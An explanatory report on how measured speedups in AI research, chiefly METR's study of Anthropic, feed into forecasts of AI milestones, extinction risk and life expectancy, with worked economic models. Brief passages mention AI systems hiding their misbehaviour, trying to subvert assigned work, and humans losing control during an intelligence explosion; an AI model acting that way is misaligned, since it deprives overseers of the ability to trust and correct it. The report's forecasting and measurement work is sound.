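# How modelled speedups in AI research translate into estimates of timelines and existential risk

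## From faster AI research to dates, risk and lifespans

AI companies use their AI systems to help build better ones. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, describe four stages of AI research and development (AI R&D): people come up with research ideas, design experiments, run them and analyse the results. AI can help at each stage, and the more it helps, the sooner more capable systems may appear. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, expect that a dramatic acceleration could bring medical cures forward by years or decades. They also warn that people could lose control of highly capable systems, which in the extreme case could lead to human extinction.

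Suppose AI makes AI research twice as fast, roughly the change of pace that the nonprofit evaluator METR found at the AI company Anthropic in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It takes four conversions to turn that speedup into estimates of when very capable AI will arrive, how likely extinction is, and how long people alive today can expect to live. Each conversion relies on its own kind of evidence.

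1. From automated tasks to labour uplift and pace of progress. AI takes over a share of the researchers' tasks, the researchers get more done, and AI capabilities improve faster. The evidence is measurement inside companies (staff surveys, counts of code, benchmark scores) together with economic theory about how labour and computing power combine to produce research.
2. From pace to arrival date. Forecasters run simulations and extend past trends to estimate when AI will reach a stated level of ability.
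3. From arrival date to probability of extinction. There is no record of past cases to count, so this step depends on the judgement of experts and forecasters, and on simple mathematical models that take such judgements as inputs.
4. From date and probability to expected lifespan. Actuarial models combine today's death rates, which statisticians know well, with assumptions about death rates after advanced AI, which nobody can yet observe.

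Each conversion starts from the result of the previous one, so an error in the first carries through to the last. Better measurement inside companies reduces uncertainty in the first conversion but not the guesswork in the third.

### Labour uplift and the pace of progress

"Twice as fast" can refer to either labour uplift or the pace of progress. Labour uplift is how many times more productive researchers are with AI than without it. The pace of progress is how fast AI capabilities improve, as a multiple of an earlier rate. At a pace of 2x, one year brings as much improvement as two years used to bring. Labour uplift is normally the larger number because research also depends on inputs other than labour.

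If AI does half of a researcher's tasks in almost no time and cannot do the other half at all, the researcher can spend every working hour on the second half and finish twice as much, an uplift of 2x. In general, if AI automates a fraction f of the work, the uplift is 1/(1 − f), so automating 75% gives 4x and 90% gives 10x. This rule is known in computer science as Amdahl's law, and METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) adopts it as a deliberately conservative assumption. The tasks that remain with humans limit the uplift, so going from 90% to 95% automation, which halves those tasks, doubles the uplift to 20x.

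A 10x uplift can mean two things. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calls the uplift "serial" if AI is as useful as having every researcher work ten times faster at everything, and "parallel" if it is as useful as having ten times as many researchers. Serial uplift is worth more because, as Cotra (2026) remarks in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, ten people working together produce less than ten times the useful output of one.

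Researchers also need computing power, or compute, to train models and test ideas, and making them more productive does not by itself give them more chips. Forecasters combine growth in training compute and improvements in algorithms into a single measure called effective compute, which is the amount of training compute an older method would need to match a newer model. If a company triples its training compute and finds an algorithm that needs half as much compute for the same result, its effective compute rises sixfold.

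A labour uplift can be much larger than the resulting speedup in AI progress, as an example with invented growth rates shows. Suppose training compute grows fourfold a year and better algorithms contribute another factor of four, so that effective compute grows sixteenfold. Doubling the pace means fitting two such years into one, a factor of 256. If training compute still grows only fourfold, algorithms have to supply the remaining factor of 64, which is three years of algorithmic progress at the old rate. Tripling the rate of algorithmic progress takes more than three times the labour, because researchers still need compute to test their ideas. On Cotra's simple assumption that labour and experiment compute matter about equally, the labour uplift has to be the square of the algorithmic speedup, which is ninefold here. Making staff nine times as productive would therefore make AI improve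 only twice as fast.

The pace can also rise without AI's help, as when a company buys chips faster, hires more people or makes a lucky discovery. The AI-attributable speedup is the part of the increase that comes from AI's help with research. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's set of safety commitments, uses this distinction. By Cotra's account, the policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration requires progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. The cause of a speedup matters to a forecaster as much as its size, because the effect of a lucky discovery may fade, whereas help from AI can grow as the AI improves.

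### Milestones and dates

"Human-level AI" is too vague to forecast a date for, so the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a series of defined milestones. Its definitions rely on research taste, meaning skill at setting research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. The operational tests below come from the group's *AI Futures Model* (2025), and the plain-language meaning of the first milestone follows its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

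| Milestone | Meaning | Operational test, for an AI placed in the present day |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | A leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Using 5% of the project's compute, it does as much coding as the human coders would without AI |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | Roughly, a company would prefer it, alone, to a team of the best human researchers working without AI | Using 1% of the compute, it shows as much research taste as a staff who were all as skilled as the top researcher; it must also qualify as an AC |
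| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | It equals or beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | With a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, it could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the US |
| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | It is far above the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks | It does those jobs at a level as far above the best human as twice the best human's lead over the median professional |

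A company with an AC might still need people to choose its experiments, and the AC need not be good at medicine, persuasion or military planning. A forecast that an AC will arrive in some year is therefore not a forecast of the cures or dangers that people associate with much more capable AI. Those come with the later milestones, so anyone calculating risk or lifespan has to state which milestone they start from.

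In this field, a timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which a given milestone is reached. People often summarise it with one year, commonly the mode or the median. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 10% chance of arriving in 2028, 20% in 2029, 15% in 2030 and 10% in 2031, and spreads the other 45% thinly over later decades. The mode, the single most likely year, is 2029. The median, the year by which the chance of arrival reaches one half, is 2031. Medians usually fall later than modes because the milestone could be delayed for decades but cannot arrive before today. If new evidence gives the forecaster good reason to rule out a long delay, probability shifts from distant years to nearer ones, which makes the median earlier but may not change the mode.

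In the simplest case, doubling the pace of research halves the time to a milestone, so one that was eight years away becomes four years away. This arithmetic holds only if the pace doubles today and stays doubled. The pace may instead keep rising as AI improves, or fall because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Cotra argues that labour uplift has to keep growing just to hold progress at its new rate. The result also depends on what the original eight-year estimate assumed. The AI Futures Model already includes the effect of AI on AI research, so anyone who halves its timelines because the pace has doubled counts at least part of the same acceleration twice. The model's dates are also partly a matter of judgement, since the AI Futures Project describes only some of its parameter values as grounded in evidence and the rest as intuitive guesses.

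### Earlier arrival and a shorter transition

Faster AI research can make a milestone arrive sooner. It can also shorten the time between roughly human-level AI and AI far beyond any human. Discussions of AI risk often treat these effects as one, though either can happen without the other.

Suppose a forecaster expects SAR in 2032 and ASI in 2036. If acceleration moves these dates to 2029 and 2033, both milestones arrive three years early and the transition between them still takes four years. If it moves only ASI, to 2033, SAR still arrives in 2032 but the transition takes one year. Forecasters usually use "timelines" for when the milestones arrive and "takeoff" for how long the transition takes. METR's simpler model covers only timelines.

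Before SAR, people direct the research and AI makes them more productive. After it, AI systems can do the research themselves, and each improvement gives the company more or better researchers for the next round. If that loop is strong enough, advances that would have taken years take months. Chan, Winter and colleagues call this an intelligence explosion. They give particular attention to software because a company can put an improved AI system to work on research almost at once, while better chips take years of manufacturing and construction. A speedup measured today comes from the earlier period, when people still direct the research, so it is fairly direct evidence about the date of AC but only weak evidence about the length of the transition after SAR.

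Arrival date and takeoff speed may still be linked. In the AI Futures Model, simulations with early arrival also tend to have a fast takeoff, partly because strong effects from automation operate both before and after the milestone. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind the model, is unsure that this is right. He reasons that if AI reaches the milestone late, companies will have accumulated vast amounts of compute by then, which could make the transition extremely fast.

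Earlier arrival leaves less time for safety research and legislation before the systems exist, while a shorter transition leaves less time to study systems close to human ability, see how they fail and correct them. An early start followed by a slow transition could leave more useful time for safety work than a late start followed by a sudden one.

### The probability of extinction

Existential risk is the probability of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Some forecasts cover only extinction, so their estimates should be lower. To connect risk with dates, forecasters use conditional probabilities, which give the chance of one event if another happens. Suppose the chance of extinction is 20% if TED-AI arrives early and 10% if it arrives late, and that early and late arrival are equally likely. The overall chance is then 15%. If news of faster research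 raises the probability of early arrival to 80%, the overall chance rises to 18%, even though neither conditional probability has changed.

If a forecaster puts the risk at 20% if AI arrives early and 10% if it arrives later, a delay would not necessarily reduce the risk by 10 percentage points. The forecaster may give the higher figure because a world in which AI arrives early is probably also one in which companies compete fiercely or capability turned out to be easy to create, and delaying AI in that world would not remove those features.

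The date itself may still matter, since safety work takes time. Models often include a rate of safety progress, which is the percentage by which the risk of launching advanced AI falls with each year of waiting. At a rate of 10% a year, a risk of 20% falls to 18% after one year and to about 12% after five. Whether faster AI research raises the risk depends on whether it speeds up safety work too. If AI doubles the pace of both safety and capability research, researchers do as much safety work as before in half the calendar time. But Chan and colleagues, in the paper on measuring automation, suggest that safety research may be harder to accelerate because it is harder to measure, especially when AI systems may hide their misbehaviour. Institutions and physical defences may also fail to keep up. AI could help design both viruses and vaccines faster, but a virus spreads by itself, while people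 still have to manufacture vaccines and give them to patients one at a time.

### Life expectancy

The last conversion uses the mortality hazard, the chance of dying per year. With a constant hazard m, life expectancy is 1/m years, so a hazard of 2.5% a year gives 40 years and one of 1% gives 100. Real hazards rise steeply with age, but assuming a constant one keeps the arithmetic simple.

Delaying advanced AI to lower the chance of extinction can shorten life expectancy, because people die while they wait. Assume that everyone faces a 2.5% annual risk of death and that advanced AI either kills everyone at launch or brings medicine that cuts this risk to 1%. If AI launches now with a 20% chance of extinction, people have an 80% chance of gaining a life expectancy of 100 more years, which gives an overall average of 80. If the launch is delayed ten years and safety work lowers the chance of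 extinction to 15%, about 22% of the people alive at the start die during the wait. The average falls to about 75 more years, including the years lived during that decade. A large enough cut in extinction risk, or a small enough medical gain, would make the delay lengthen life expectancy instead.

The choice of which number should guide a decision depends partly on whose lives count. On a person-affecting view, only the interests of people who already exist count, and their life expectancy captures much of what is at stake. Extinction would also prevent the lives of everyone who might have been born later. A person who gives those lives weight could favour the ten-year wait in this example, even though the average person alive today would lose about five years of life.

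## Measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research

To turn a speedup into dates, a forecaster needs to know how fast a company's models are improving and how much of that speed comes from AI. Most studies measure something narrower, such as how long a programmer takes to do one task or how much extra work employees believe they get done. METR's investigation at Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, provides the most direct measurement of a whole company's pace.

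### METR's investigation at Anthropic

In August, Anthropic had judged that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI (Benzinga, 2026). It said it had become less sure of this because its most concrete tests no longer showed improvements in its models. According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (2026), the company invited METR to look into the claim. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors.) Four METR researchers worked on this for 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October.

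Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), reprints METR's summary of the data it received. Anthropic provided benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute figures, records of algorithmic improvements, headcounts, counts of code, spending on AI agents and internal staff surveys. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff, which excluded particularly sensitive topics. Anthropic declined a few requests for data. METR relied on two Anthropic employees, who collected much of the material, analysed it and gave METR feedback.

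The main published measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index combines many benchmarks into one score, which can keep rising after models have reached the top score on any single benchmark. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) lists three unreleased models in this comparison that finished training between July and October 2026.

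Since October 2025, the scores have risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic's models gained about as much in that year as in the previous two. METR repeated the analysis with other statistical methods, other sets of benchmarks and some models left out, and almost every version gave a figure near two. The unreleased models strengthen the result. According to Mowshowitz, they raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, and someone looking only at public models could still argue that Anthropic had made one sudden jump and then returned to its old pace.

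METR also made an overall estimate based on everything the team saw. Most of the staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3x or 3x. That range reflects their judgement, whereas the interval around 1.9x comes from a statistical fit. Team members disagreed, and METR had thought beforehand that a marked acceleration would be surprising, since research tends to bring diminishing returns.

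### What made the models improve faster

METR had Anthropic's compute figures and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Models generally improve when a company trains them with more compute, and Anthropic does use more than it did, but growth in compute was already part of the earlier trend. Compute could explain the faster pace only if it were growing faster than before.

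The remaining explanations include a burst of hiring, a new source of data or a research breakthrough. Rodriguez reports that METR thought such events might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it had lasted so long. METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the speedup as of October 2026.

Only part of the support for this guess is public. The acceleration began at about the time when Claude, Anthropic's AI model, became able to write code by itself for hours. This evidence is weakened by METR's view that causes other than AI probably also played a large role in late 2025, when the scores began to rise faster. Some support also comes from interviews. One Anthropic researcher credited promising discoveries to how "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". Staff told METR that AI mostly helps people with their research and seldom does it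 alone. That may be changing. By Anthropic's own count, Claude led almost none of the company's research work early in 2026 but about a quarter of it in August, under human supervision.

METR also looked for bottlenecks that might stop the acceleration within the next 12 months, such as a shortage of data, compute for training or experiments, or ideas for better algorithms. It found no significant ones, but was not confident about this because its view had changed several times as more detailed information came in.

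### What outsiders cannot check

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Their agreement allowed Anthropic to redact any non-public information. It also allowed METR to publish its overall conclusions, which depended on the redacted material, and to disclose that they did.

Outsiders can therefore discuss the index but cannot reconstruct the 80% estimate or the search for bottlenecks. This matters especially because they might have weighed the hidden evidence differently. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very unsure how to combine it.

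Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were redacted because they are commercially sensitive and might show other companies how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

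Some critics doubt that METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that AI companies can still choose whether to grant this kind of access, whereas banks must admit examiners. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free use of their models. Its findings were still inconvenient for Anthropic. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* (2026) quotes METR's judgement that the public version of the August risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Rodriguez reports that METR calculated a speedup of 1.97x from the company's private numbers, just under two. Anthropic has since stated in a filing for its stock market listing that it has crossed its own threshold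 of two years' progress in one.

### Objections to the twofold estimate

The philosopher Toby Ord accepts the benchmark scores but interprets them differently. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and a larger run usually brings a one-off jump in ability. According to Rodriguez, Ord argues that after allowing for this jump, the scores show progress only about 1.4 times as fast as before.

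Some figures Anthropic published earlier in 2026 fit this interpretation. Its best models up to Claude Opus 4.6 gained about 13.6 index points a year. Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that trend, or about five months of growth, but Opus 4.7, a later and less capable model, scored only about one point above it. Ord's argument is also consistent with METR's finding on compute. A company's training compute can grow at a steady average rate and still arrive in large steps, and a large step in one year makes that year look fast.

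Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the test scores were never METR's main reason for its conclusion and only appear to be because Anthropic redacted the other evidence. METR has said that the redacted evidence made it take the twofold figure more seriously. Both statements may well be true, but the public can accept them only by trusting METR on the point in dispute.

METR says it may also be overestimating the speedup because Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025, the baseline for the comparison, may have been unusually slow. Anthropic's speedup looks smaller when its models are compared with other companies' models instead of its own earlier ones. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up with its rivals, or may have tuned its models less closely to the tests than they did. If it was catching up, the twofold figure would be a poor guide to the leading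 company's pace, because repeating an advance is usually easier than making it first. The economist Karthik Tadepalli expected to cast doubt on the finding but was convinced after checking it against public data.

METR studied only one company, so its report cannot show whether others have sped up as much. In April 2026, Epoch AI, the research group behind the original index, looked across the whole industry and tested four measures of AI ability for a change of pace since 2023. Three showed strong evidence of one: the capabilities index, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time. The best-fitting pattern had separate trends for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and for other models. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as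 fast as the others. Several other curves fitted nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

This makes it more plausible that Anthropic's acceleration is real, but it also makes the cause harder to identify. A new way of training models can raise the pace of progress for a long time without AI helping with the research. Trend analysis of this kind can show that the pace changed and roughly when, but explaining why requires evidence from inside the companies.

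Most of these measures also rely on tasks that a computer can grade. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that results on such tasks overstate AI's abilities. Using data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI, Naam finds that real work is messier than benchmark tasks and that AI handles much shorter stretches of it than benchmarks suggest. At OpenAI, the length of real tasks that AI completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. Similarly, METR's *Notes* (2026) describes an earlier check by the group, which found that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written code changes that passed a popular benchmark's automatic tests.

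METR agrees that it does not know whether progress on messy tasks has sped up as much. It replies that the index can also understate progress, because AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, even though mathematics scores have not risen much faster than before. Naam could use little data from Anthropic, because the company has not published the kind of detail that OpenAI has. His evidence is a strong reason not to equate a benchmark score with useful research, but it does not show that METR measured Anthropic's scores wrongly.

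### How 2x becomes a 1.7x AI-attributable speedup

METR's figure of about 2x describes the total change of pace, whatever its causes. The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the speedup due to AI is 1.7x, based on METR's figure and METR's guess that "perhaps ≈80%" of the current acceleration is due to AI.

AI's 80% share of a doubling can be calculated in two ways. If the causes multiply, the 80% applies to the logarithm of the speedup, so AI contributes a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.74, and everything else contributes 2^0.2, or about 1.15. If the causes add, the 80% applies to the increase over the old pace. A doubling adds 1 to an old pace of 1, and AI supplies 0.8 of that, so the speedup from AI alone is 1.8.

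If the total speedup is exactly 2x, the logarithmic method gives 1.74x, which rounds to the published 1.7x, while the other method gives 1.8x. If it is 1.9x, as in the index, both methods round to 1.7x, so the published figure fits either one. The table applies each method to several estimates of the total speedup, with AI's share fixed at 80%.

| Total speedup | AI's part if causes multiply | AI's part if causes add |
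|---|---|---|
| 1.3x (METR's low figure) | 1.23x | 1.24x |
| 1.4x (Ord's interpretation) | 1.31x | 1.32x |
| 1.9x (index) | 1.67x | 1.72x |
| 2x (METR's overall estimate) | 1.74x | 1.80x |
| 3x (METR's high figure) | 2.41x | 2.60x |

The choice of method matters much less than the uncertainty in the total acceleration. AI's share of that acceleration is also uncertain. METR's more cautious wording is that a majority is probably due to AI, and a share of just 50% would reduce the AI-attributable speedup to about 1.4x under the logarithmic method. The 1.7x figure is therefore less precise than it looks, because it combines a wide-ranging estimate of the total with an informed guess about AI's share.

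Even so, it made the group's forecasters expect the later milestones much sooner. They stress that a 1.7x pace is a much bigger change than a 1.7x labour uplift.

### Trials with individual programmers

A randomised trial can isolate the effect of AI, which METR's study of one company could not. Each task is randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI, so any consistent difference in time must come from the AI. The best-known such trial dates from early 2025, when the tools were far weaker. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker et al., 2025) covered 246 tasks done by 16 programmers, who had worked on the software projects in question for an average of five years. The tasks took 19% longer with AI.

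The programmers did not notice that AI had slowed them down. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed that it had saved them 20%. On a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, they would have needed 119 minutes with it and believed that they had spent about 80. Outside experts were even further off, with economists predicting a saving of 39% and machine learning researchers 38%.

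The slowdown occurred among experienced people working on large projects they knew well, and the result is now dated because later models have long surpassed the tools they used. Their misjudgement of how the tools affected their speed remains more relevant, because so much of the recent evidence consists of people's estimates of their own speedup.

METR tried to repeat its trial with newer tools, but reported in February 2026 that the attempt had broken down (METR 2026). A growing number of programmers refused to take part because they did not want to do even some of their tasks without AI. Those who refused probably gained the most from AI, so their absence would have lowered the measured speedup. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who volunteered. Some participants ran several AI agents at once, which made the time they recorded for each task unreliable.

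METR thought that AI was probably speeding programmers up more than it had a year earlier, but called its data very weak evidence of how much. The difficulties METR had in measuring the speedup are likely to recur, because as AI becomes more useful, fewer people will agree to give it up for an experiment, and it makes less sense to time one task while agents are working on others.

METR has looked for a substitute in records of AI use. Amy Deng studied 5,305 transcripts of METR's technical staff working with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to estimate how much time it might have saved them. She used the results to set an upper limit on the productivity gain, because people may give an agent jobs they would never have done themselves, and the hours saved on those jobs do not count fully as extra output.

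Even a perfect trial of this type would measure only how long certain people take to do certain tasks. A programmer who finishes in half the time may then wait for an experiment to run or for a colleague to review the code.

### What employees report about themselves

Surveys cover a person's whole job, including parts that trials cannot time. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how AI tools affected their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median gain in the value of the work was 1.4x to 2x, depending on the wording of the question. The gains may differ because people can use AI to produce a lot of work that matters less than what they would otherwise have done. Respondents estimated that the gain in value was 1.3x in March 2025 and 2x in March 2026, and expected it to reach 2.5x by March 2027.

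METR saw reasons to doubt the size of these numbers, including that its own staff gave the lowest answers. METR's staff study AI productivity, so their low answers may reflect what they learned from the 2025 trial. AI may also help less with their particular work.

Estimates from inside Anthropic are much higher and have risen quickly. A LessWrong post by wunan (2026) cites an Anthropic document in which heavy users of AI reported a median uplift of 2x and a mean of more than 3x. By April 2026, the company was citing an uplift of 4x with Mythos Preview. In METR's November report, staff who used the most capable internal model estimated that they were, on average, around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

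It is unclear what such a number means. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (2026) interprets the 4x as a serial uplift, meaning that employees would do all their work 4x faster, including meetings and thinking. Its author thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's AI provided that much uplift. *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), published shortly before the Mythos announcement, gives an outside estimate of about a 1.6x speedup in research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic, up from 1.4x at the start of the year.

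The 12x figure came from informal polls on Slack and from interviews. An employee who answers "12x" may be thinking of the tasks that AI does best, or of work that nobody would attempt without it. METR had already criticised Anthropic's surveys in May. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which examined a risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, recommended a larger sample, different framing and more finely graded answers. METR wrote that it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low if it had relied only on the evidence in the original risk report. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

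A 12x uplift is compatible with a 2x pace because a company's pace depends on compute as well as labour. METR considers the self-reports consistent with a doubling, but they would also be consistent with other figures. They are probably most useful for showing the direction of change, as staff report a larger effect with each new model.

Counts of code don't depend on people's memory or enthusiasm, but they can overstate gains in productivity. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that the company's engineers each merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years. It says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the amount of code and not its quality. Kwa found that if each new line were as good and as concise as an old one, an eightfold rise would imply that coding agents alone make a researcher more than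 twice as productive. This held under every standard economic model he tried. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree, and AI-written code may well be longer than the code people used to write.

### Public records and proposed measures

Researchers can check for a speedup using public records, without any company's permission. METR has separated the human and AI contributions to the NanoGPT speedrun, an open contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush, also at METR, have examined the rate of published discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms. Such records can show whether the pace of progress in an open field has changed, but they may miss advances that companies keep secret.

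Researchers have also proposed measures that companies could report regularly. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest tracking how researchers divide their time, what share of research spending goes to computing and other capital instead of staff, and how often AI systems try to subvert the work they are given. A shift of spending from salaries to AI agents would be harder to exaggerate than an answer in a poll. METR has asked Anthropic to publish indicators that would give earlier warning than staff surveys do. Anthropic has said it will give six METR staff access to its premises and researchers similar to that of an employee, which could allow METR to repeat its measurements as new models arrive.

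## Economic models of how automated tasks raise the pace of progress

Economists use a production function, a formula for how much output a given mix of inputs yields, to relate the number of tasks AI has taken over to how much faster AI is improving. The formula is needed because a count of automated tasks does not show the speedup by itself. In AI research, the inputs are computing power and labour from both people and AI systems. The output is better software, meaning algorithms, training data and anything else that improves AI without more chips. A further equation describes how quickly the easy discoveries run out, and so whether a speedup lasts, fades or leads to further speedups.

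### From tasks to pace

If AI takes over a fraction f of research tasks, the labour uplift under Amdahl's law is 1/(1 − f). This formula applies when researchers cannot make up for a slow task by doing more of a fast one. In practice, a team might replace some careful planning with hundreds of quick automated tests, which would make the uplift larger.

The next step combines labour with compute. A common choice is the Cobb-Douglas function, in which research output R is

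R = L^α × C^ζ

Here L is labour, including the uplift, and C is compute for research. The exponents α and ζ set how much each input matters, so a 1% rise in labour raises output by about α%. If α is 0.25, doubling labour multiplies output by 2^0.25, or about 1.19, and doubling output takes 16 times as much labour. At any given moment, software improves in proportion to research output, so the same multiplier applies to the pace of software progress.

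| Share of tasks AI has taken over | Labour uplift | Pace of software progress if α = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.33x | 1.07x |
| 50% | 2x | 1.19x |
| 75% | 4x | 1.41x |
| about 88% | 8.4x | 1.7x |
| about 94% | 16x | 2x |
| 99% | 100x | 3.2x |

The AI Futures Project estimates that AI currently makes software progress 1.7 times as fast. As the table shows, this is a much larger claim than saying that AI makes researchers 1.7 times as productive. With α at 0.25, that productivity gain would speed up software progress by only 14%, and reaching a 1.7x pace would take 8.4 times as much labour.

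These results depend heavily on α, which nobody has measured well. A 1.7x pace takes 2.9 times the labour if α is 0.5, as in Cotra's assumption that labour and compute matter equally, but about 200 times the labour if α is 0.1.

The table also covers software alone, whereas the 1.7x estimate comes from the overall improvement of Anthropic's models. If growth in training compute provides half of overall progress and does not speed up, software has to improve 2.4 times as fast for the overall pace to reach 1.7x. That requires 33 times the labour if α is 0.25. Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of about 12x, which would be just enough if α were 0.35. The staff reports and the measured pace can therefore both be right only if labour matters somewhat more than the table assumes. The 12x figure comes from informal polls, which are too weak as evidence to settle the value of α.

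### Why a speedup fades

Software gets harder to improve as researchers use up the easier ideas. The usual equation for this is

S' = R × S^(1−β)

where S is the efficiency of the software, S' is how fast it improves and β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. Dividing both sides by S gives the proportional growth rate, R/S^β. Each time efficiency doubles, a company needs 2^β times as much research output to keep improving at the same rate. If β is 0.5, it needs 41% more for every doubling.

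Suppose β is 0.5, software normally improves fivefold a year, and AI multiplies research output by 1.7 once, with other inputs growing as before. Software at first improves 1.7 times as fast. But the company then reaches the harder discoveries sooner, so its pace gradually falls back towards the old rate. It ends up about eight months ahead of its old schedule, and that lead stops growing. The pace stays high only if better AI keeps taking over more of the work.

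### Kwa's model

In February 2026, METR published Thomas Kwa's model of that process. It uses the equations above and adds one for automation, in which the automated share f follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve as effective compute grows. Kwa started from the AI Futures Model, which has 33 parameters, and his model has eight. He describes the assumptions behind them as basically educated guesses.

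| What the model needs | Kwa's assumption |
|---|---|
| Growth of software efficiency in January 2026 | 5x a year |
| Share of AI research automated in January 2026 (f) | 25% to 50%, an uplift of 1.33x to 2x |
| Slowness of automation (1/v) | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| Labour's share of the returns to research inputs, α/(α + ζ) | 0.12 to 0.35 |
| Combined returns to labour and compute (α + ζ) | 0.8 to 1 |
| How quickly ideas get harder to find (β) | 0.3 to 1 |
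| Human labour | Doubles every year until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
| Compute | Grows 2.6x a year until 2029; yearly growth then falls from 2x in 2030 to 1.25x in 2058 |

The slower automation is, the more AI has to improve before it takes over more work. Going from 50% to 73% automation requires effective compute to grow by a factor of e^(1/v), where v is the speed of automation. This factor is about 4.5 at the fast end of Kwa's range and 67 at the slow end.

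One simulated year uses values from inside the ranges: α = 0.25, ζ = 0.65, β = 0.65, 1/v = 3, and 40% automation at the start of 2026. During the year compute grows 2.6-fold and software fivefold, so effective compute grows 13-fold and automation rises to about 61%. This raises the labour uplift from 1.7x to 2.6x. The number of staff also doubles, so total labour triples. The extra labour raises research output by about a third, and the extra compute raises it by a further 86%. Research output therefore ends the year about 2.5 times as high, but it would have had to be 2.8 times as high to keep software growing fivefold a year, so software growth slows to about fourfold a year.

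In this example, automation alone adds only about 11% to research output in the first year, and most of the growth comes from chips and hiring. Automation keeps rising because effective compute still grows about tenfold a year. Effective compute must grow about three-million-fold to take automation from 40% to 99%, which at that rate takes six and a half years, until mid-2032.

Kwa's full set of simulations gives nearly the same result, a median date of 2032 for 99% automation of AI research. In most runs, research output by 2035 is 300 to 3,000 times its starting level. The date depends most on β and on how slowly automation proceeds. Setting β to 0.9 moves the median to 2034, and only a high β combined with slow automation moves it past 2036. Labour's share of the returns makes little difference because labour and compute both grow quickly.

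Kwa made three assumptions that he expected to delay the result: AI never automates every task, people cannot substitute automated tasks for the others, and AI's abilities do not grow faster than exponentially unless the inputs do. He also left out the possibility that AI acquires far better research taste than people have. His choice of a Cobb-Douglas function works in the opposite direction, because it sets no upper limit on what more labour or compute can achieve. Kwa could not test the model against the past because AI automated very little research before 2025.

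The estimated 1.7x speedup at Anthropic is a partial test of the model. With the values in the worked example, software progress in October 2026 would be about 1.2 times as fast as it would be without AI. The model reaches 1.7x by then only with the most favourable end of three ranges at once: 50% automation at the start of the year, the fastest spread of automation and the highest α. If the 1.7x estimate is right, 2032 is probably too late, but if the middle of Kwa's ranges is right, much of Anthropic's acceleration had some other cause.

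### When research feeds on itself

In Kwa's model, people always do some of the work, while other models start from the day AI can do all of it. From then on, a company's research labour depends on how many copies of its AI it can run. Doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many copies, so labour grows in proportion to S.

Replacing L with S and holding compute fixed makes research output proportional to S^α. The growth rate of software is then proportional to S^α/S^β, or S^(α−β). Growth speeds up as software improves if α is larger than β, and slows down if β is larger. Economists express this condition as a ratio, r = α/β, which is above 1 when growth speeds up.

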